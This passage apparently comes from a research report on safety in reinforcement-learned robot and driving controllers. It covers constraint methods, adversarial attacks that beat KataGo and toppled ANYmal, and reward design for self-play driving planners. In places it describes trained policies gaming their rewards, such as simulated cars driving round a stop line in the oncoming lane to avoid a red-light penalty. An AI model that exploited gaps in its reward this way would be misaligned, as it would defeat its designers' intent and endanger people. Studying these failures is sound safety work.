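A policy may strain a robot's motors despite a penalty if running harder earns enough extra reward. Suppose a robot earns 10 per step for speed while respecting a torque limit and 12 while exceeding it, with a penalty of 3 for each step above the limit. Exceeding the limit earns only 9 after the penalty, so the robot does better to respect it. If the designers double the reward for speed but leave the penalty unchanged, respecting the limit earns 20 and exceeding it earns 21 after the penalty, so the robot now does better to strain its motors.

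A constraint instead forbids a behavior or limits how often the policy may do it. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to train several kinds of legged robot, and report that they had to tune only one reward coefficient.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, present a simpler way to apply constraints, called Constraints as Terminations. Each time the robot breaks a limit, it loses a share of all the reward it would have earned from then on. The share for a given limit is

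δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

with a maximum of p. If several limits are broken at once, only the largest share counts. For example, if the largest recent violation was 2 Nm over the torque limit and p is 0.25, exceeding the limit by 1 Nm costs 12.5% of the future reward.

This loss grows with the reward at stake. In the example above, suppose the designers replace the penalty with a loss of 5% per step above the limit and use the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Staying within the limit is then worth 990 in total, and exceeding it at every step is worth about 190. Doubling the reward for speed doubles both totals, so staying within the limit remains the better choice.

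The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because a policy could otherwise gain by ending negative rewards early. To avoid this, *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and sets any total that is still negative to zero.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested their method on Solo-12, a light robot whose motors should not exceed 3 Nm. They set p to 1 for hitting the ground with the body or knees and for putting more than 50 N on a foot. For most other limits, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could discover how to move before they tightened the limits. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot nearly always breaks at least one.

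In simulation on flat ground, the trained robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When trained with N-P3O, another constrained method, it exceeded the limit 8% of the time and followed speed commands less well. The comparison did not include ordinary penalties, so these figures do not show how much constraints improve on them.

On the real robot, they compared two ways of making it move at the commanded speed. One rewarded it for doing so, and the other treated too large a speed error as a broken limit. They made 40 attempts at each of four obstacles:

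| How the robot learned to follow speed commands | Success, all obstacles | Time above torque limit, all obstacles | Success, stairs climbed sideways | Time above torque limit, stairs climbed sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.4% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 0.3% |
| Constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 1.8% |

The robot rewarded for keeping the commanded speed often would not climb the stairs sideways, where it could see less of the ground ahead. A version trained with speed as a constraint succeeded twice as often on those stairs but exceeded the torque limit more. The researchers suspect that this version was more likely to try unsafe movements to keep up the commanded speed.

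The torque limit therefore still acted as a penalty, although the researchers call it a constraint. With p below 1, a policy can break the limit briefly if that lets it continue towards a larger reward. The method does not check or block commands after training, so any restraint comes from what the policy has learned.

Constraints can also cause failures when they don't suit the terrain. To produce natural movement, Chane-Sane and colleagues required a level body and a tidy gait on flat ground, but they switched these rules off on obstacles. When they left the rules on everywhere, the average success rate fell to 34% and the robot exceeded its torque limit more often, 3.7% of the time, because a robot has to tilt its body to climb a platform.

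He and colleagues compared penalizing collisions with constraining them when training a robot to avoid obstacles. The policy trained with a constraint collided in 9.1% of simulated runs, compared with 21.7% for the agile policy, which was trained with a penalty. However, the constrained policy was slower, averaging 1.41 m/s compared with 2.39 m/s. Adding the team's recovery system to the constrained policy reduced collisions to 2.8% and average speed to 1.22 m/s.

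### Harm to people nearby

Most of these penalties and limits protect the robot rather than the people near it. A limit on foot force discourages hard landings, but it does not apply when the robot's body hits someone's leg. A torque limit may make a robot push less hard, but a running robot can still knock a person over without exceeding it.

The Go1's collision penalty depends on which part of the robot makes contact, but not on what it hits or how fast. The penalty is the same for brushing against a box at 1 m/s as for running into a child at 3.1 m/s, when the robot has nearly ten times the kinetic energy. The robot could still learn to avoid people from this penalty, since a person appears as an obstacle in its camera images. But the penalty doesn't train it to keep farther from a person than from a box, or to hit the box rather than the person if it can't avoid both.

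The training obstacles were also stationary cylinders with a radius of 40 cm, not people. In real tests, the robot did dodge people walking past, a swinging leg and a moving pushchair, because it rechecked V as the obstacle moved. He and colleagues warn that it may still collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot.

The robot also estimates distances only within 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Someone approaching from behind does not affect V, so the recovery policy will not take over to avoid them. He et al. suggest adding more cameras.

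## Do these controllers hold back when conditions are unfamiliar?

The Go1 can hit someone its camera never sees, but a controller can also fail when it has all the relevant information, because the situation differs from those it trained on. People often slow down in unfamiliar situations, such as on a strange road in fog. There is little sign that reinforcement-learned controllers do the same by default, even when they outperform people in familiar conditions. For most of the robots that do respond to unfamiliar conditions, engineers added an uncertainty estimate and a rule for acting on it.

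### Why training does not teach it

A policy that would slow down in fog and one that would not can act identically throughout training if the simulator contains no fog. Both then earn the same reward, so training does not favor the careful one.

A neural network also produces an action for any input. Suppose a robot has learned to drive faster the farther away the nearest obstacle is, and has trained only on distances up to 10 metres. If a glass wall makes its sensor report 40 metres, the network may output a higher speed than it ever did in training, without any warning. Kaufmann and colleagues caution that Swift could fail in a similar way if the lighting changed.

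*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) argues that standard learning methods have no notion of safe behaviour under uncertainty. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers usually build caution in by hand for each task, which is error-prone. Its algorithm estimates the uncertainty about the reward and looks for a policy that is robust to it.

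### The Go program that missed a simple trap

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's internal values.

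The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this completely. A second adversary, trained afterwards with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

KataGo searches ahead before each move, and more search makes it stronger. The second adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked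 KataGo bot.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before its group was captured, often until the move before. Go programs tend to play safe when they are ahead, but KataGo could not protect a group it did not evaluate as in danger. More search made its evaluation of the decisive positions more accurate, but a program has no reason to search longer when its estimate is already confident.

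In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary rarely won. But after the adversary trained further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original type had caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports how well an attack on the December 2023 version worked against deeper search.

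| Program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences still had some effect. The nine-round version beat the earlier adversaries it had trained against. One new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. However, most of the successful attacks used variations of the same ring, which people can easily learn to recognise. One other attack was entirely new and led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason.

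Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may rarely explore such positions. Training against a league of varied opponents might help, although AlphaStar trained that way and MaNa could still repeatedly draw the AlphaStar prototype's whole army back to base.

These win rates describe a worst case, since the adversaries needed a great deal of training to find the positions. They do not measure how often KataGo misjudges unfamiliar positions that arise by chance, but they do show that a highly skilled system can make an elementary mistake while its estimate is confident.

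### Small errors that topple a walking robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, applied the same idea to the four-legged robot ANYmal. They attacked a policy that had walked through tunnels and caves in a robotics competition and rarely failed in practice. Their adversary could change the operator's speed commands and add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. The adversary lost reward for every moment the robot stayed up, and the researchers limited how quickly it could change its interference to keep the errors realistic.

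The adversary made the robot fall on flat ground in simulation. It also toppled the real robot, although the researchers stopped that test early to protect the hardware. When they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees, the robot did not fall. Errors of almost 3 degrees occurred during ordinary indoor walking, so the attack's errors were plausible in size but came in an unusually harmful sequence.

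Ordinary tests could easily have missed such weaknesses. In 1,000 trials, random pushes of up to 100 newtons never toppled a robot using a simpler walking policy, while an adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. In another test, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with pushes and steering commands, and only three succeeded.

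The researchers then continued training the competition policy, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. A newly trained adversary could not topple the improved robot, even with errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot followed speed commands about as well as before.

This defence did better than those in Go, but the evidence for it is more limited. Shi and colleagues describe one failed attempt to attack the improved policy, and other adversaries might find other weaknesses, as happened with the simpler policy. After they trained that policy to withstand pushes from one side, a new adversary toppled it mainly by pushing from the other.

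The study recorded only falls, so it does not show whether the robot became more careful before it fell. The robot also had little sign that conditions were unfamiliar, because each false reading was believable on its own. The results are stronger evidence of hidden weaknesses than of a lack of caution.

Later work extends these methods. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests another kind of attack on a simulated ANYmal, and *Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots against adversaries so that they walk and move more robustly.

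### A humanoid that slowed down

*Watch Your Step* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that slowed down in unfamiliar conditions. The robot, a Unitree G1, predicts where its next two steps will land and looks at the terrain only around those places. On a real course, it slowed before a 0.55-metre gap and a 0.6-metre drop, both larger than any in its training. Before the drop, it also lowered its body and put one foot forward to catch itself. Its reward favoured keeping to the commanded speed and had no term that encouraged this behaviour.

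The researchers suggest that the robot slowed down because it was uncertain about the terrain, but they did not test this. It may instead have learned to be careful at small gaps and steps and done the same at larger ones, in which case it was responding to a familiar hazard rather than an unfamiliar situation. A better test would use terrain that looks new but is easy to walk on, because only a robot that responds to novelty would slow down there.

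In simulation, the G1 covered 84.6% of the commanded distance on familiar kinds of terrain and 83.1% on five new kinds. But it fell more often on the new terrain, in 5.2% of runs compared with 3.3%. Any caution it had did not prevent these extra falls, though some may have happened because the new terrain was harder.

### Using disagreement as a warning

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) built a system that predicts the chance of a collision from a camera image and a planned series of movements, and slows the robot down when that prediction is uncertain. They wanted a small drone and a model car to learn about collisions by crashing, but only at low speed.

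A single network trained to predict collisions may give a confident but wrong prediction for an image unlike any in its training data. Training it to predict its own error as well does not reliably solve this, because it learns the size of its errors from the same familiar images. Kahn and colleagues therefore trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the robot's experience. The networks' predictions tend to agree in situations where the robot has plenty of experience, because their samples contain similar examples. When the robot has little experience of a situation, the predictions depend more on each network's sample and starting values, so they tend to differ.

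Each network gives a score f, which is higher when a collision is more likely. The system takes the average score, adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation between scores, and turns the result into a probability:

P = L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f), where L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

It then multiplies this probability by the square of the robot's speed to get the collision cost. If the networks' predictions differ, the probability rises, and a planner that minimises the total cost chooses a lower speed.

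For illustration, suppose the average score is −3 and λ is 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2, P is about 7%, and with a standard deviation of 2, it is about 73%. If the robot aims for 1.6 m/s and its total cost at speed v is

(v − 1.6)² + 5Pv²

then its best speed is 1.19 m/s in the first case and 0.34 m/s in the second. The average prediction is the same in both, so only the disagreement slows the robot down.

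In simulation, a drone that ignored uncertainty eventually flew close to the desired speed but had fast collisions while learning. Adding an uncertainty term, based on disagreement between networks, made the collisions slower. The researchers then replaced the term with a constant to check whether it was just slowing the drone everywhere. Small constants did not make training safer, and a very large one did so only by greatly reducing performance. The disagreement between networks was therefore useful for determining where to be careful.

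The real drone also crashed less with the uncertainty term, particularly at higher speeds, but took longer to approach the desired speed. With the term, the model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, and its final performance was similar to its performance without the term. That comparison used only two complete experiments per setting.

As with Liu's small drone, the robot's caution was only partly learned. It learned which situations were uncertain, but the researchers decided that it should slow down in them and by how much.

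### Where disagreement fails

Disagreement is useful only if the networks make different mistakes. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real robots, which had to make decisions quickly. Because so few networks can give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each network to produce more predictions with little extra computation. However, dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty. A robot may crash at speed if the estimate is too low, while one that is too high keeps the robot slow and may prevent it from ever learning the task well.

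Different networks can also share a weakness. The ring attack worked to some extent on several separately developed Go programs, and even on the one with a vision transformer. Agreement between such programs would have been poor evidence that a ring was safe, although nobody has tested a system that combines them.

### What newer robots do

A newer design changes which sensors the robot uses instead of how fast it walks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk both with and without a depth camera. One network estimates the shape of the terrain from the camera images, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. A gate uses this information to determine whether the robot should use the camera. If not, the robot relies on its joint and motion sensors.

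The gate learned from deliberately corrupted images that the researchers had labelled as unreliable. They then tested three versions of the system in simulation with more severe corruption, over 100 runs on each type of ground:

| Version | Rough flat ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher policy never practised without vision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
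| Practised without vision, but no uncertainty estimate or gate | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| Complete system | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from practice at walking without reliable vision. The uncertainty estimate and gate added 4 to 22 percentage points. On the real robot, the complete system succeeded in nearly all conditions, including when the camera was covered or had a bright light shining into it. The main exception was strong motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

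This design relies on the kind of single-network uncertainty estimate that Kahn and colleagues considered unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. Training on corrupted images makes some of those inputs familiar, and the gate also rejected two kinds of corruption that were not in its training data. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training cannot cover every possible fault and that the uncertainty value does not measure the size of the error.

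The fallback also keeps following the commanded speed. That may be fine on stairs, but a robot that loses its vision just before a wide gap would need to stop. The researchers left gaps and other parkour obstacles out of the corruption test because no policy could cross them reliably without vision.

Other systems pass uncertainty to a planner. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes a model trained only on flat ground and at a limited range of speeds. On new terrain and at new speeds, its uncertainty rose along with its errors in predicting where the robot's feet would land. A planner could use a map of this uncertainty to choose a more familiar route or a lower speed.

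### Better recognition or fewer surprises?

Developers could reply that a robot does not need to recognise unfamiliar conditions if its training covers nearly everything it will meet. Randomised training works partly in this way. A simulated robot trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks from Shi's adversary than one trained without them, although it still fell.

A robot's crash rate can fall without the robot getting better at recognising unfamiliar situations. Suppose it never crashes in familiar situations and crashes in half of unfamiliar ones. If broader training reduces unfamiliar situations from 2% of its runs to 0.2%, its crash rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, even though it still crashes in half of the unfamiliar situations it meets.

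In Go and in Shi's walking robot, training on an attack protected the controller against that attack and some similar ones, but the researchers did not report that either controller became more careful when it faced a new one. The clearest evidence that a controller can detect unfamiliar conditions comes from systems with a separate uncertainty estimate, such as Kahn's, and even that estimate detects only some kinds of unfamiliarity. Heyrman's humanoid may be an exception, but its caution has more than one possible explanation.

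Broader training can also make a robot too cautious. Training with widely varied physics sometimes did this, and Shi and colleagues warn that training on too many adversarial runs can too.

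## What do driving policies learn when they are trained by reward?

An automated car's planner sets the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Usually, other software estimates the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and a conventional controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Developers can train a planner to imitate human drivers in recorded traffic, or they can train it by reinforcement learning in simulation, as Sony did for its racing agents. Many developers now combine the two methods.

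### Why copying gives little practice in danger

Good drivers rarely come close to a collision, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to avoid one at the last moment. A planner that copies them also makes small errors, which take the car into positions the recordings do not cover, where its next error is likely to be larger. Imitation also has no separate penalty for a crash, even though a planner can match the human's path almost perfectly and still clip a parked car.

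*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained by copying that failed to respond properly to a car braking ahead, because its training data contained too few moments before a stop. A version trained in simulated traffic slowed early, then steered round the stopped car. On one simulated benchmark, this kind of training raised the score by 14.6 points over copying alone.

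### Adding a reward to imitation

An early large test of the combination came from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their planner maximised

expected return + λ × log-probability of the human driver's actions

where λ sets the weight on imitation. In familiar situations, the planner could learn from both parts. In situations that the recordings did not cover, it had to rely mainly on the reward.

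The reward covered only safety. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, the collision term was

min(d − 1, 0)

so the planner lost nothing at a metre or more, 0.5 at half a metre and 1 on contact. A similar term applied near the edge of the road. The reward therefore penalised near misses as well as collisions, but it gave nothing for progress, which the planner had to learn from the human drivers.

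Lu and colleagues tested planners on recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated their original movements. They ranked the scenes by how likely another Waymo planner was to have a collision or near miss in them. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. These results are for planners trained on the hardest 10% of scenes:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
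|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined planner failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Over all scenes it failed slightly more often, although that difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less ground, so it may have avoided some failures just by driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress made the planner cover much more distance with little loss of safety, but a large reward made it fail more often.

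In the 40 failures examined for each planner, the combined planner clipped objects in 8 cases and left the road in 2, compared with 16 and 8 for the better imitation planner. But in 15 cases, compared with 6 for imitation, another car hit the combined planner after it had departed from what the human driver did. Replayed cars cannot brake, so some of these collisions might not have happened on a real road.

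### A planner that never saw a human drive

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a planner without recordings of human driving. It drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator called Gigaflow in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine. Each simulated map had up to 150 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network.

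| Event | Reward | Range of the weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 | Fixed |
| Colliding | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or turning uncomfortably hard | −w for each limit exceeded, at every step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Following the lane's centre and direction | A small reward, with penalties for straying or driving against traffic | Varies |
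| Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second | Fixed |

Reversing and time spent moving also carried small penalties. Every simulated driver drew its own weights at the start of a run and could observe them, but not those of other drivers. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason, so that the planner would not learn to depend on other drivers' cooperation. After training, an engineer can change the driving style by choosing the weights, without retraining.

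The trained planner collided very rarely, although its collision penalties look lenient. Even at the highest weight, the penalty for hitting a car at 10 m/s is 4, the same size as the reward for four waypoints. By the break-even calculation of Knox and colleagues, a very poor driver would be acceptable under such a reward. The planner probably avoided collisions because hitting another car seldom gets a driver to its next waypoint sooner than a short wait does.

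When the wait is long, discounting can make running a red light the better choice. Gigaflow's discount factor was 0.999 per 0.3-second step. Suppose a car at a red light has rewards worth 10 ahead of it. Waiting 10 seconds reduces their value by about 0.33, which is less than the maximum penalty of 1 for running the light. Waiting a minute reduces it by about 1.8, so the car would do better to run the light. The researchers avoided teaching this behavior by limiting red lights to 10 seconds in training. They found that the planner still waited at the much longer red lights in some benchmarks, presumably because training had never given it a reason to run them.

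### Three million kilometres between incidents

In a long simulated test, the planner averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Incidents included any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

However, every car in that test ran the same planner with its collision and off-road weights at their maximum. The researchers had also removed the random errors in how cars responded to commands, restored ordinary traffic lights, and let the cars make decisions more often than in training. They also imposed a safety margin by making each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The result shows that cautious copies of the planner can share a road, which is much easier than sharing it with people.

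Tests with other kinds of traffic are more informative. In 44,097 short scenes based on Waymo recordings, the planner collided 187 times. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that only five were avoidable and the planner's fault. Most of the others happened because a rule-driven car swerved into the planner's car or because the scene began with a collision. The planner drove 7% farther than the human drivers had, so it did not avoid collisions by driving slowly.

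### What emerged and what the reward specified

Apple trained a driving planner with a reward that had separate terms for lane-keeping, stopping at red lights and smooth driving, but none for merging or giving way. The planner still learned to take turns where lanes joined, turn across oncoming traffic, resolve gridlock and turn round when an accident blocked the road.

In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car got through without incident. The planner had become safer and better at pushing into traffic without any increase in the collision penalty. The merging cars still relied on other cars run by the same planner to let them in.

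Cars trained this way can learn to negotiate with each other without following the rules that human drivers expect. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks with a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the cars changed who gave way in only one encounter.

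The planner had no specific reward for giving way to pedestrians either. It stopped for 39% of people waiting at a crossing. When the person was already walking, it stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%.

Even the rules that Sisask and colleagues wrote into the reward had gaps. The reward penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the correct lane, so some cars learned to drive round it in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations reviewed. Most of the others happened because the training simulator and the test defined a violation differently.

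In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried a much simpler reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. In recorded traffic, their self-play planner could be rather aggressive and drive through narrow gaps. They then trained another planner with the same reward plus a penalty for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. In one example, this second planner waited for the other cars to pass.

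The human data reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, with almost no loss of progress. But the planner left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%, and its overall success rate stayed at about 97%. The reward and the amount of simulated practice were the same, so some of the restraint came from people's driving.

Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Apple's approach for needing nine individually tuned reward terms, whereas the Apple paper calls its reward minimalistic. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers. The descriptions are compatible, since nine terms are few for city driving but still reflect many decisions about how a car should behave.

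### Never going and forcing a way through

A planner can fail by never proceeding or by forcing its way through, and the weights on progress and collisions help determine which. Suppose that joining a busy road safely is worth 1 to a planner, a collision −C and waiting 0. By the same break-even calculation as for whole trips, joining pays whenever the chance of a collision is below

1 / (1 + C)

The planner will accept any gap with a risk below 20% when C is 4, below 2% when C is 49, and below 0.05% when C is 1,999. At the highest setting, it will never join if even the safest gap carries a risk of 0.1%.

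More skill can change this behaviour under the same reward weights, as with overtaking in Gran Turismo. If better control reduces the risk in the safest gap to 0.01%, the planner that never joined will start joining, and the one with a low penalty will start using tighter gaps.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives examples of both failures from simulated driving. A policy trained with a simple collision penalty learned to stay almost still and had a collision rate of only 0.083. Another, whose reward combined speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering, averaged 25 km/h and had a collision rate of 0.293. Per kilometre, however, the nearly stationary policy had an extremely high collision rate, so which policy appears safer can depend on the measure used.

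The same trade-off appears in planners that weigh progress against safety as they drive. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a learned planner's output in this way. On 36 simulated routes, removing the system's progress term cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car covered only 57.6% of each route on average.

Sisask and colleagues measured the effect of the weights within a single policy. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in about half of all collisions, although only about a fifth of pairs included such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so a car with a high weight could do little to avoid a collision with a low-weight car. Raising the weight on leaving the road above 0.25 had no further effect, since the policy already had nothing to gain from doing so.

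Some newer rewards multiply progress by a measure of safety instead of adding the two. In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a plan earns up to 1 for progress if it avoids a collision, and −1 if it does not. *CorrectionPlanner* rewards progress because a planner may otherwise crawl to avoid collisions. But a plan with full progress and a collision risk of p earns 1 − 2p on average, which is more than it would earn by standing still if the risk is below 50%. This reward discourages crawling much more strongly than crashing, so the planner's caution has to come largely from its earlier training on human driving.

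### Recent planners and models that reason

How developers apply the reward can matter as much as how they weight its parts. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of improving a publicly released driving model. Both start with imitation, but one then rewards each planned path without driving it, while the other makes the simulated car carry out its plans, so that its actions affect the situations it faces next (closed-loop training). The test used 180 events chosen for how the released model fails.

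| Training | Success when driving |
|---|---|
| Released model | 82.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for planned paths | 78.1% |
| Imitation, then reward for driving | 95.2% |
| Reward for driving, without the imitation stage | 84.8% |

A small error in a planned path can matter because the car repeats it every time it plans again. The last version also stalled in 14.1% of events and had a total failure rate of 15.2%, so most of its failures were probably stalls, which imitation helped to prevent.

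Developers have begun to use reinforcement learning to train driving models built from language models, including some that reason before they act. *ReasonBreak* (2026) notes that NVIDIA trained its reasoning model Alpamayo 1 by supervised learning and added reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model that reasons in an internal code more than it improved models that reason in text or don't reason at all. The code represents possible actions and their predicted outcomes, so it may be more useful for driving than text.

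These models still depend on someone's choice of reward. In *CLEAR* (2026), which trains a driving model based on a small vision-language model, the reward is

route progress × soft penalties − hard penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1. The hard penalty applies to events such as collisions and running red lights, which also end the run. The reward scores the car's driving and has no term for the quality of any explanation it gives.

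Real-car tests of such models are rare and small. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes trials in which a safety driver stood ready to brake. The original model passed a hazard safely in one of five trials, compared with four of five after one kind of further training and two of five after another. In control trials, the most successful version drove about as fast as the original, which suggests that it had not just become slower everywhere. However, five trials per version are too few to establish how much safer it was.

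### How real is the simulated traffic?

In the earlier example of joining a road, suppose that the planner will have a collision unless the driver behind brakes. If 99% of simulated drivers brake, the risk is 1%, and a planner with a penalty of 49 should go. If only 90% of real drivers brake, the risk is 10% and it should wait. A planner trained in the simulation would still force its way in on a real road, because it learned among drivers who brake more often.

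Self-play can produce this error because the other drivers have learned the same customs. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Sisask and colleagues found that their planner relied too heavily on cooperation. When it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car in a different simulator, both cars stopped and neither made room. Replayed traffic causes the opposite problem because recorded cars never yield. This can make reasonable merging look dangerous and teach a planner to hesitate.

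Simulated road users also move unrealistically. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists follow the same equations of motion as its cars. A planner trained among them never encounters a person stepping sideways off a kerb. Most of these planners also receive the positions of other road users directly, without the errors of a real perception system.

Published results seldom include enough information about near misses to show whether a planner gained speed by cutting its safety margins. On the nuPlan benchmark, Apple's planner scored higher for progress than PDM-Hybrid, a strong earlier planner (93.6 compared with 90.2), and also scored higher for keeping enough time before a possible collision (93.8 compared with 93.5). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show how their planner's overall benchmark scores rose during training, but they do not report the time-to-collision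 score for each stage.

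## Did robotaxis become more assertive, and who decided that they should?

Waymo says it set out to make its robotaxis more assertive, and people in San Francisco noticed the difference during 2025. Until then, the cars had a reputation for extreme caution. Regulators have since investigated the cars for illegally passing school buses, and Waymo traced many of those violations to an unintended effect of a software change.

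### What people saw and what Waymo said

For the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) collected accounts from the San Francisco area. One driver followed two Waymo cars that changed lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. A man at a crosswalk said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. A frequent passenger said the cars sometimes got closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. She also found them more useful than before, because an earlier ride had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

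The evidence for rolling stops is weaker. A resident had heard from a friend about a car that slowed at a junction without stopping, and Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

In September 2025, two police officers on patrol in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make a U-turn at a junction where a sign forbade it. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo operator apologised through its speaker. At the time, California police could not legally cite a car without a driver.

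Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now go round the truck as a person would. Ludwick would not discuss particular violations.

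These accounts show that Waymo wanted a change, but not how much the cars' driving changed, since nobody counted lane changes or timed the cars at crossings before and after. They also describe aggression more than risk-taking. A car that accelerates just behind a pedestrian may startle them with little chance of hitting them, and going around a truck is safe if the other lane is clear.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

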